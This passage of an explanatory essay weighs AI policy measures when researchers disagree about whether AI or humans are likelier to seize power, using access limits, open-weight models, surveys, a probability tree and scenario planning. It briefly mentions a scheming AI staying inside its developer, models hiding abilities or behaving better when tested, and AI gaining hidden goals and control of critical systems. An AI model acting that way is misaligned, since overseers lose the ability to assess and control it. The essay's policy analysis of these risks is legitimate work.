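A should support the restriction and B should oppose it, although they agree about the overall risk and about what the restriction does. Given these effects, the restriction lowers the total risk as estimated by anyone who attributes more than half of it to AI takeover, whether their total is 2% or 60%. People argue most about the overall probability of disaster. It affects how much a good precaution is worth, but a government can't use it to determine whether this restriction is good.

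Adding the two risks also treats the outcomes as equally bad. In *AI-enabled coups*, a forum discussion of the report by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, one commenter supposed that human takeover is only a tenth as bad as AI takeover. If B accepted that ratio, the restriction would lower B's weighted total from 5.6 (4 + 1.6) to 4.4 (2 + 2.4), and B would support it after all. Two people who agree on every probability can therefore give opposite advice if they disagree about how bad each outcome is.

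The commenter went further and suggested that a human takeover might be the best thing that could happen, because it would end the race that makes AI takeover likely. In this view, losing a tenth of the future's value for certain is better than a 30% chance of losing all of it. Another participant replied that anyone attempting such a coup would have to trust AI to carry it out, since most people would oppose the plan and couldn't be asked to check the AI's work. If the AI then handed over power as promised, it was probably trustworthy anyway, and the coup would mostly have prevented a future in which nobody took over. This is a good reply, but it shows that a planner has to make many further judgements before the probabilities are useful.

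### Who may use the best models?

The US government tried a restriction like the one in the example in June 2026. It ordered Anthropic to stop non-Americans from using Mythos 5 and Fable 5, then its most powerful models, according to Dawn's *US crackdown on top AI fuels open-source surge*. Screening every user was complicated, so Anthropic took both models offline. OpenAI then agreed to let the government approve each customer for GPT-5.6.

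People who fear that criminals will misuse AI have reason to welcome restrictions on access to it, but the same restrictions give people who fear a coup reason to worry. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* describes how a few officials or executives could gain the means to seize power by demanding exclusive access on security grounds.

The restrictions may also have weakened control. Dawn reports that they increased interest in open-weight models, especially Chinese ones. The developer of such a model publishes its weights, so anyone can download, change and run it, and no company or government can take it back. Google, Anthropic and OpenAI's combined share of use on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to different models, fell from 55% in January to 33% in June. Most of that period came before the restrictions, and open models are cheaper, so the restrictions can explain only part of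 the fall. Open models also tend to catch up quickly with closed ones, as *Beyond the Binary* (2026) describes, so restricting access to the best closed models may not keep people from similar capabilities for long.

Even researcher A would need to know what kind of AI takeover to expect. A schemer like Agent-4 in *AI 2027* stays inside the company that made it, so a ban on outside customers would do little to stop it. Barak points out that closed environments give AI more chances to fail unnoticed, whereas millions of users and independent researchers can examine a public model. He adds that national security and training the next model are the riskiest uses of AI, so a system reliable enough for those should be safe enough to release publicly with good protections.

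Barak would rather release models widely and monitor how people use them. A North Korean intelligence officer might as well try an American model if he risks only a refusal, but he has much more to lose if he might be detected. Monitoring conflicts with users' privacy, which Barak calls one of the strongest defences against tyranny, but a company that keeps no record of what its users ask may miss somebody building a weapon. He suggests letting only AI monitors read the records, under strict rules about what they may report.

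### Should anyone be able to download them?

*When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?*, published in June 2025 by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, considers a harder case, in which open models are good enough to help amateurs make biological weapons. Greenblatt estimated that releasing such models would kill about 100,000 people a year on average, mostly through a small chance of a pandemic like COVID-19. He still thought the benefits probably outweighed the deaths.

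His reason was that he worried more about AI takeover, which he thought had a roughly 30% chance of happening. Open models let researchers outside the big companies retrain a powerful system and look inside it, and they make the public more aware of what AI can do. Both could make a takeover less likely. Greenblatt expected AI to kill perhaps 20% of humanity on average, or about 1.6 billion people. He didn't say how much open models would reduce this, but a reduction of one part in a thousand would save 1.6 million lives, more than the extra pandemic deaths over ten years. For someone who expects AI to kill 1% of humanity, the same proportional reduction would save only about 82,000 lives, fewer than the extra pandemic deaths in a single year.

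The benefit is also much less certain than the harm. One commenter had found little evidence that safety researchers used the largest open models, since most worked with small ones. Greenblatt called release "a large tax in blood" and would not campaign for it, but thought people worried about takeover shouldn't campaign against it either. He expected to change his mind once models could speed up AI research by about half or survive and copy themselves without help. Models have improved a great deal since then and may already have reached that point.

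Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, is also reluctant to oppose open models, but for a different reason. In *My response to AI 2027*, Buterin (2025) objected that the scenario's leading AI gains almost godlike powers while everyone else's defences stay about the same. He argued that if the strongest AI can cover the prairies with factories by 2030, the second strongest should be able to install air filters and virus sensors in people's buildings.

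Buterin estimated that cleaner air could cut the spread of an airborne disease by a factor of 4, immediate testing by a factor of 3, and stronger immune systems by a factor of 1.5. Together these would cut it by a factor of 18, so a patient who would have infected 18 people would infect only one. He didn't expect people to win such a war cleanly, but he thought a good chance of failing even partly might deter an AI that already held a powerful position.

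On this view, defence is hopeless mainly when one developer gets very far ahead. Keeping AI closed and helping a well-meaning company win the race, which some people recommend as protection, could therefore create that danger. Buterin still wanted superintelligence to arrive as slowly as possible, and did not think speeding up AI progress was good just because the AI was open source.

In *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, a commenter doubted that anybody builds defences in advance. The commenter asked why, if defensive AI always keeps up, nobody had an AI ready to talk people out of the delusions that chatbots had encouraged, and added that governments hadn't even stopped risky virus research after COVID-19. According to Zvi Mowshowitz in *AI #179 Part 2*, the United States has since banned federal funding for such research but still allows others to do it. A partial ban more than six years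 after the pandemic began supports the commenter more than it supports Buterin.

Mowshowitz thinks the most capable open models are unsafe and that nothing can fix this. The proposed AI Kill Switch Act would require large AI companies to be able to shut down their models in an emergency. Nobody can shut down a model that thousands of people have downloaded, so the bill in effect exempts open models. People who expect to have to switch off a hostile AI will see this exemption as dangerous, while people who fear what a government might do with the switch may welcome it.

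### One project or several?

Governments could also merge the leading AI companies into a single project. A participant in *AI-enabled coups* guessed that this would lower the risk from misaligned AI but raise the risk of human takeover. Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson studied the question in Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?*, where AGI means AI that can match people at most mental work. They found it very unclear whether merging would help, but their best guess was that it would probably do more harm than good by concentrating power.

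The same participant thought that reducing the risk of human takeover doesn't usually increase the risk of AI takeover, and regarded the single project as something of an exception. If that is right, far fewer precautions trade one risk against the other than the argument about control and distribution might suggest, though those that do include some of the largest decisions a government could make about AI.

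### What safety leaders want more of

In February 2026, the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders in the field, asked attendees what they expected and where effort should go. *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* gives the answers of the 59 who agreed to share them. Their estimates of the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100 ranged from 5 to 95%, with a median of 25%.

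Of the 59 respondents, 43 wanted more work on AI-enabled human takeover, the most popular answer about priorities. Opinion on AI takeover was more divided. On a scale from −2 for "much less" effort to +2 for "much more", the average was −0.14, compared with +0.78 for human takeover. People who expected AI to be able to do over 90% of jobs by 2032 leaned towards more work on misaligned AI, while those who expected it later leaned substantially towards less. Perhaps those who expect more time also expect researchers to solve more of the problem before it matters.

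These answers don't show that the leaders consider human takeover more likely. One respondent called all the issues extremely important and said the answers reflected which ones seemed most neglected. Someone like researcher A could want more work on human takeover simply because hardly anyone is doing it.

Commenters also objected to the question itself, which was where the community should direct more or fewer resources "on the current margin". It didn't specify whether the total was fixed. People who assumed it was had to take effort away from one risk to give more to another, but people who assumed it could grow could ask for more of everything, so an average of their answers is hard to interpret.

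The same commenters disputed how well the attendees represented the field. One argued that the organisers had invited people partly because they shared a particular outlook, and had then given them a reading list with prominent essays on human takeover. This commenter thought the group represented perhaps 30% of thinking about AI safety. Another named five schools of thought outside that outlook, including the one around MIRI, and an attendee replied that about half of the five were decently represented. An organiser accepted that the event selected for people worried about existential risk, but thought that many had probably answered the survey before seeing the essays and had considered these questions long before. The survey is therefore better evidence of what one influential group wants than of what the field thinks.

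### Is the talk too vague to act on?

Some planners may lack usable advice, which is a more basic problem than conflicting advice. In *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure*, Dubber and Lazar (2025) complain that accounts of losing control, including those by Yudkowsky, Bostrom, and Kulveit and colleagues, show that a catastrophe is conceivable but give no "action-relevant guidance". They argue that even writers who explain why an AI's goals might clash with human interests don't explain how that clash would lead to large-scale damage. A reader could conclude that people can safely wait for clearer signs unless AI improves very suddenly.

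The first part of the complaint is reasonable, since a government can't prepare for a route that nobody has described. If some routes are much easier than others, it makes sense to identify them and start there. But the conclusion about waiting doesn't follow, because not knowing how an attack would happen isn't evidence that it is far away. The complaint also applies less than it used to, now that people can study *AI 2027*, RAND's work on extinction and the records of the Hugging Face break-in.

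People who avoid naming a scenario can reply that naming one encourages everyone to defend against only that one. Dubber and Lazar chose autonomous cyberweapons for their paper, and defences against those would do little to stop an engineered disease. An official who has just spent a billion dollars blocking one route may also be reluctant to consider another.

But refusing to be specific also makes it harder to plan defences. *AI 2027* described its final attack in enough detail for Buterin to work out what surviving it would take. Local authorities would have to run their own security instead of relying on the leading AI. That AI must also be unable to hack everyone's defences at once, or to control what people read and hear so completely that nobody wants to resist. All three conditions would matter in many other attacks, and Buterin could not have identified them from a claim that AI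 would win somehow. He also warned against treating either his arguments or the details of *AI 2027* as near-certain.

### Disagreement, money and politics

Some precautions stall even when people agree on them. When Amodei called for a slowdown in September, the four biggest AI companies endorsed one within nine hours (Berkowitz, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, 2026). More than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies had already signed a petition asking the US government to help control the pace of automated AI research (NDTV, *Musk, Altman Say They Agree With Anthropic CEO*, 2026).

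People with very different fears can support a slowdown. Amodei was worried about a swarm of agents taking over the internet, while Buterin worries about a single AI with no serious rivals. The Business Times' *Anthropic CEO urges slower AI development as Altman, Musk rally behind call* listed obstacles to a slowdown that had little to do with takeover scenarios. The companies compete fiercely with one another and with Chinese firms, competition law might forbid them to coordinate, and investors want growth. Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to sell shares to the public at the time.

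A slowdown doesn't fully avoid the conflict between control and distribution. Barak warns that a pause could lock in today's leading companies, much as the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty favoured countries that had already tested nuclear weapons. Inspections strict enough to enforce a pause could also concentrate power. And if companies had to stop training new models but could keep selling old ones, they might compete harder for customers before the pause ended. These are reasons to design a pause carefully, and Barak wants a verified one to remain an option.

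Security professionals seem to have a similar problem. In a survey that IST's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* describes, 61% thought an AI-caused catastrophe was already likely enough to make them question the push to maintain American leadership in AI. Yet one respondent expected safety to keep taking second place to rapid development. President Trump, by contrast, said that "very negative forces" were raising exaggerated concerns, according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*. Even if researchers agreed on the most likely scenario, they would not have answered the objection that every scenario is exaggerated.

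Financial interests are easiest to see in the dispute over open models. In July 2026, 25 companies and other organisations signed a letter against restricting such models, according to The News International's *Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft defend open-weight AI against proposed US bans*. They argued that open models promote competition and let outside researchers find weaknesses. Nearly 150 organisations eventually signed. Hindustan Times' *Don't close the doors on open-weight AI* points out that Nvidia sells more chips in more places if many small developers build AI. Anthropic did not sign. Its chief executive opposes a ban, but the newspaper notes that the controls he prefers would favour companies that already own a lot of computing power.

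OpenAI signed the letter. But The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions* cites a New York Times report that OpenAI and Anthropic were privately lobbying for restrictions on Chinese open models, which compete with theirs on price. No view about how AI might take over easily explains both the signature and the lobbying.

The researchers' disagreement helps these companies defend what they want. A company that profits from open models can quote researchers who sincerely fear that a few men will control the best AI, while one that sells closed models can quote those who fear that humans will lose control of it. A politician who would rather do nothing can quote both groups. Agreement among researchers would remove some of these excuses, and it would matter most for decisions such as open release, where their advice conflicts. It would probably do much less to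 cause a slowdown, because the heads of the leading companies already say they want one and still have strong reasons not to slow down first.

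## Can plans be made without agreement on the scenario?

Waiting for researchers to agree on a takeover scenario is a poor plan. The RAND report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) warns that experts may keep disagreeing until events show who was right. In the meantime, planners can work out which disagreements matter most and look for measures that would help in several scenarios.

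### A tree of assumptions

At AI Safety Camp 2026, a research programme, a group led by Sean Herrington built an online tool that breaks an estimate of the likelihood of catastrophe into parts. In *We made a map of the doom debate*, Herrington, Hindoian and colleagues explain that they wanted a structure people could accept whatever they believed about AI, so they built it entirely from statements of probability.

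The user chooses a disaster, such as human extinction, and a period, such as 30 years. The tree divides possible futures into branches that don't overlap and together cover every case. For each branch, the user estimates how likely that kind of future is and how likely the disaster would be in it. The total risk is the sum over all the branches of

P(branch) × P(catastrophe given branch)

The tree has four splits. The first is whether AI makes the catastrophe more likely. If it does, most of the danger may come from one AI system or from several. The branch for several systems includes AIs that fight one another, AIs that conspire against people, and countries that panic about their rivals' AI.

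If one system is the main danger, it may or may not have an internal model of the disaster it could cause. A simple missile-detection system that a nuclear power had put in charge of retaliation would not have one. Among AIs that do, a hostile superintelligence would expect its own actions to cause the disaster, while a well-meaning AI that makes a terrible mistake would not.

Building the tree made Herrington's group take mistakes of this kind more seriously. They compare people who dismiss such mistakes to a chimpanzee who thinks that humans, being clever enough to reach the moon, would never be stupid enough to change their own planet's climate.

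### Finding the crux

Suppose two researchers, C and D, agree that AI makes catastrophe more likely and need only the split between one dominant AI and several.

| | Chance of a single dominant AI | Chance of catastrophe if there is one | Chance of catastrophe if there are several | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 80% | 30% | 10% | 26% |
| D | 30% | 30% | 5% | 12.5% |

C's total is 0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 26%, and D's is 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.05 = 12.5%. If D persuaded C only about the chance of a single dominant AI, C's total would fall to 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 16%. If D persuaded C only about the danger from several systems, C's total would fall to 25%. Their disagreement about the chance of a single dominant AI therefore accounts for most of the gap. C and D should spend their time on whether one developer will pull far ahead, and much less on how several AI systems would behave.

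The online tool does this calculation for every estimate in the tree. It also calculates sensitivity, which is how much the total changes when one estimate changes slightly, and the two results can differ. Raising C's estimate of the chance of a single dominant AI by one percentage point adds 0.2 points to C's total, and so does raising C's estimate of the chance of catastrophe with several systems by the same amount. But C and D are 50 points apart on one of these estimates and only 5 on the other. C's total is most sensitive to the estimate of the danger from a single AI, which is the same for C and D.

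Agreeing on one estimate can even widen the gap between two people's totals. If D had put the danger from several systems at 15%, D's total would be 19.5%. If C then accepted the 15% figure, C's total would rise from 26% to 27%.

### What the tree leaves out

Several readers thought the group had chosen the wrong splits for its tree. Two thought it didn't matter whether the AI has a model of the disaster. One said the tree lacked questions about how fast AI will improve, whether current alignment methods will keep working, and whether governments will take extinction seriously. Another said their estimate depended mostly on how hard alignment is and whether countries will sign a strong enough treaty banning dangerous AI. A defender of the tree replied that a structure meant for everyone will always have parts that some people find meaningless and others find essential.

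Users can allow for a treaty by lowering their estimates of catastrophe, but the estimates don't record the reason. If one person expects a treaty and another expects alignment to be easy, they could enter the same figure, and the tool would show no disagreement between them.

The tree also doesn't distinguish an AI that seizes power for itself from one that obeys a human usurper, which is a problem for planners. Researchers A and B, who gave opposite advice about restricting access to the best AI models, disagreed about that distinction, so they could fill in the whole tree with identical numbers and still disagree about access. The tool includes ready-made worldviews for well-known people, but an AI estimated these from public statements and the people have not endorsed them, so comparing them is a poor way to find out what those people disagree about.

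Some earlier diagrams included ways to prevent the disaster. *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (2016) used fault trees, which engineers draw to show the combinations of failures that lead to an accident, and added measures that could interrupt these pathways. In a later diagram, Sam Clarke and colleagues connected 26 factors, so that a planner could represent a policy as a change to one of them. Convergence Analysis, a research group that studies AI risk, likes this feature but considers the approach fragile, because it takes a lot of work to get right and a simple chart of causes and effects is unlikely to capture something so complex and unprecedented.

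### Planning for several futures

Convergence Analysis recommends scenario planning alongside forecasting, because neither AI experts nor forecasters have predicted AI reliably. Planners imagine several futures and test each plan against all of them, so they do not have to agree on which is most likely. In its April 2024 research agenda, *AI Clarity*, Convergence Analysis sets the goal of finding strategies that best reduce existential risk across all plausible scenarios.

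Planners start by choosing *parameters*, which are uncertain features of the world that affect what they should do. Examples are the arrival date of very powerful AI and the difficulty of alignment. A scenario combines one value for each parameter. Three possible dates and three levels of difficulty give nine scenarios, few enough to think through one at a time.

Combinations of parameters matter because one parameter can affect whether a change in another is good or bad. Most people who worry about AI would rather powerful AI arrived in 20 years than in five. But if alignment turned out to be easy, powerful AI might do more good than harm, and an early arrival could be better.

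Within each scenario, planners can compare a plan with a threat model or with a "theory of victory", an account of how humanity comes through safely. Convergence Analysis thinks theories of victory may be more useful, because designing a plan to reach one outcome is easier than designing one to avoid many. In a good theory of victory, the risk of catastrophe should also keep falling over time. If it stayed at 1% a year, the chance of catastrophe within a century would be 63% (1 − 0.99^100).

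### From millions of scenarios to a handful

There are soon too many scenarios to examine one by one. Ten parameters with five values each give 5^10, or 9,765,625, combinations. A planner who spent one minute on each, day and night, would need more than 18 years to test a single plan against them all. Convergence Analysis puts the usual limit for this kind of reasoning at four to six parameters. It cites a study of European competition law whose parameters gave 486 combinations. The researchers examined nearly all the parameters separately rather than in combination, so they could not see most of the effects of combining them.

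*Morphological analysis* reduces the number of scenarios by excluding those with values that can't occur together. In the example with ten parameters, there are 45 pairs of parameters and 25 pairs of values for each, so planners judge 1,125 pairs of values instead of nearly ten million scenarios. Ruling out one pair of values removes all 390,625 (5^8) scenarios that contain it.

Kilian, Ventura and Bailey (2022), in *Examining the Differential Risk from High-level Artificial Intelligence*, used a version of this method with a survey. Their 14 parameters had 47 values in total, which gave 15,116,544 combinations. They asked experts in the public and private sectors to rate likelihood and impact, then used a computer to find values that fitted together in the experts' answers. This produced four clusters, including "accelerating change" and "shadow intelligent networks", and they wrote a story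 for each.

Four scenarios are easy to work with, but Convergence Analysis points out that they predict the future only as well as the experts do. They also reflect what the experts find plausible, so a scenario that few experts believe in can be left out even if it would be the hardest to survive.

The British government uses a simpler version. The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) describes how the office made its first set of scenarios in 2023. Staff combined the two extremes of five uncertainties, which gave 32 combinations, and removed the implausible ones, leaving 13. Experts then voted for the five they found most diverse and informative. The 2026 set also has five scenarios, based on six uncertainties, each on a scale from 1 to 5. In "Slow Burn", progress slows and security measures contain most harms. In "Take-Off", AI systems have picked up hidden goals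 during training and gained significant control over critical systems. Officials use the scenarios to test policies, and the office does not estimate how likely each one is.

Researchers who can't agree on a scenario may also disagree about which ones to discard. The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, has published an unusually open account of its choices. Its staff cut 25 parameters to nine yes-or-no questions, which give 512 combinations, and grouped the combinations they kept into about ten storylines. After further review, these became the five scenarios in *Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025).

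One of the parameters they dropped was a jump from half-automated AI research to superintelligence in less than a month. They reasoned that it would mainly make misalignment more likely. Someone who expects the "brain in a box" scenario would probably have kept that parameter before any other. The staff also left out futures in which powerful open models cause no large-scale harm, because they thought misuse mattered more to policymakers, though they did not consider such futures unlikely. A government that tests a ban on open models only in the remaining scenarios will find the ban more attractive than it should.

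The centre asked 20 outside experts to challenge its choices, which helps but can't remove the problem. *Risk assessment at AGI companies* (2023) notes that scenario analysis provides no guidance on choosing and combining the driving forces, so the result depends largely on who takes part. Planners also can't test a policy against scenarios nobody has written down, such as those behind the "other" answers in the 2020 survey.

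### A measure that both researchers can support

A planner can still make progress with only two scenarios. Researcher A attributes 16 of the 20 points of takeover risk to AI, and Researcher B attributes 16 to humans. Restricting access halves the risk from AI and raises the risk from humans by half. Suppose that releasing the models widely would halve the risk from humans and raise the risk from AI by half, and that a more modest measure would cut both risks by a fifth.

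| Policy | Total risk if A is right | Total risk if B is right | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 20% | 20% | 6 points |
| Restrict access | 14% | 26% | 12 points |
| Release widely | 26% | 14% | 12 points |
| Cut both risks by a fifth | 16% | 16% | 2 points |

*Regret* is the difference between the risk under the chosen policy and the lowest risk any policy could have achieved. That lowest risk is 14% whichever researcher is right. If the government restricts access and B is right, the risk is 26%, so the regret is 12 percentage points. The modest measure is neither researcher's first choice, but its regret is never more than 2 points.

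A government can take into account its own opinion about who is right. If it thinks there is a probability *w* that A is right, restricting access leaves an expected risk of 26 − 12*w* per cent. This is below the modest measure's 16% only when *w* is greater than 10/12, so the government should prefer the restriction only if it is more than about 83% sure of A's view. With these numbers, it can choose the modest measure without any agreement, but needs something close to agreement before choosing the more divisive restriction.

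A government that adopts the modest measure must still decide whether to restrict access, since it could do both. Assuming the effects multiply, adding the restriction would lower the risk to 11.2% if A is right but raise it to 20.8% if B is. Comparing regrets also has a weakness, since it gives equal weight to a view that hardly anyone holds and one that most researchers share. And the example assumes that some measure reduces both risks.

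### What real measures still assume

Sarma and colleagues list investments they consider worthwhile regardless of when or in what way powerful AI arrives. For governments, these include technical expertise, the ability to evaluate AI systems, ways of tracking what AI can do, and forums for international coordination. Language models drafted most of the RAND report, with researchers directing and checking them, so its resemblance to other advice in the field is weak evidence that the advice is right. But there are good reasons to make most of these investments, and to add incident reporting and crisis plans.

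Incident reporting requires companies to tell the authorities quickly when an AI system misbehaves or someone misuses it. It could reveal both a misaligned system and a user who is planning a coup, and the Medicare breach showed how slow companies can be without it. But it would warn of an AI takeover only if Barak is right that a dangerous AI would give itself away early, and it would not warn of a human takeover if the people seizing power were the ones who had to file the report. If people lose control gradually, there may never be an incident to report.

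A crisis plan sets out in advance who may do what in an emergency. In RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise, some steps made sense against any attacker, and officials could prepare those without knowing which threat to expect. But a plan only helps if people have time to act between the first sign of an attack and defeat, and in the fastest scenarios they have almost none. B would also want to know who gets the emergency powers, because an official who is allowed to take over data centres and communications in a crisis has much of what someone would need to seize power.

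Independent testing can show that a model is able to hack a network or help with a biological weapon, which matters whether the attacker is a human or an AI. But to show that a model is safe, testers have to assume that it isn't hiding its abilities or behaving better because it recognises the test. International forums depend on the leading countries preferring limits to trying to win the race. Someone who expects the winner to gain a decisive strategic advantage has reason to doubt that those countries would accept limits.

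Even a sensible measure can have side effects that one researcher fears more than the other. Sarma and colleagues warn that badly designed rules can favour large companies over start-ups and concentrate power among a few developers. Suppose such a rule cut the risk of AI takeover by a fifth but raised the risk of human takeover by a fifth. A's total would fall to 17.6% and B's would rise to 22.4%, so the two would again give opposite advice.

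All these measures also take time to set up. Some heads of AI companies forecast human-level AI between 2026 and 2029, and Sarma and colleagues accept that many of their proposals might not be ready by then. They advise governments to start immediately with whatever they can do quickly. A reporting deadline or a list of emergency contacts might take months, whereas a new testing institute could take years.

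They also want governments to agree on signs that would make them revisit slower plans, such as AI doing more than half of AI research or completing software projects lasting several weeks without help. But they advise against automatic responses, because nobody can say in advance exactly what such a sign will mean. They note that AI has already passed several milestones that would have seemed remarkable a few years ago, and none changed policy dramatically. A government could at least decide beforehand which officials must meet when a sign appears and how soon they must publish a decision.
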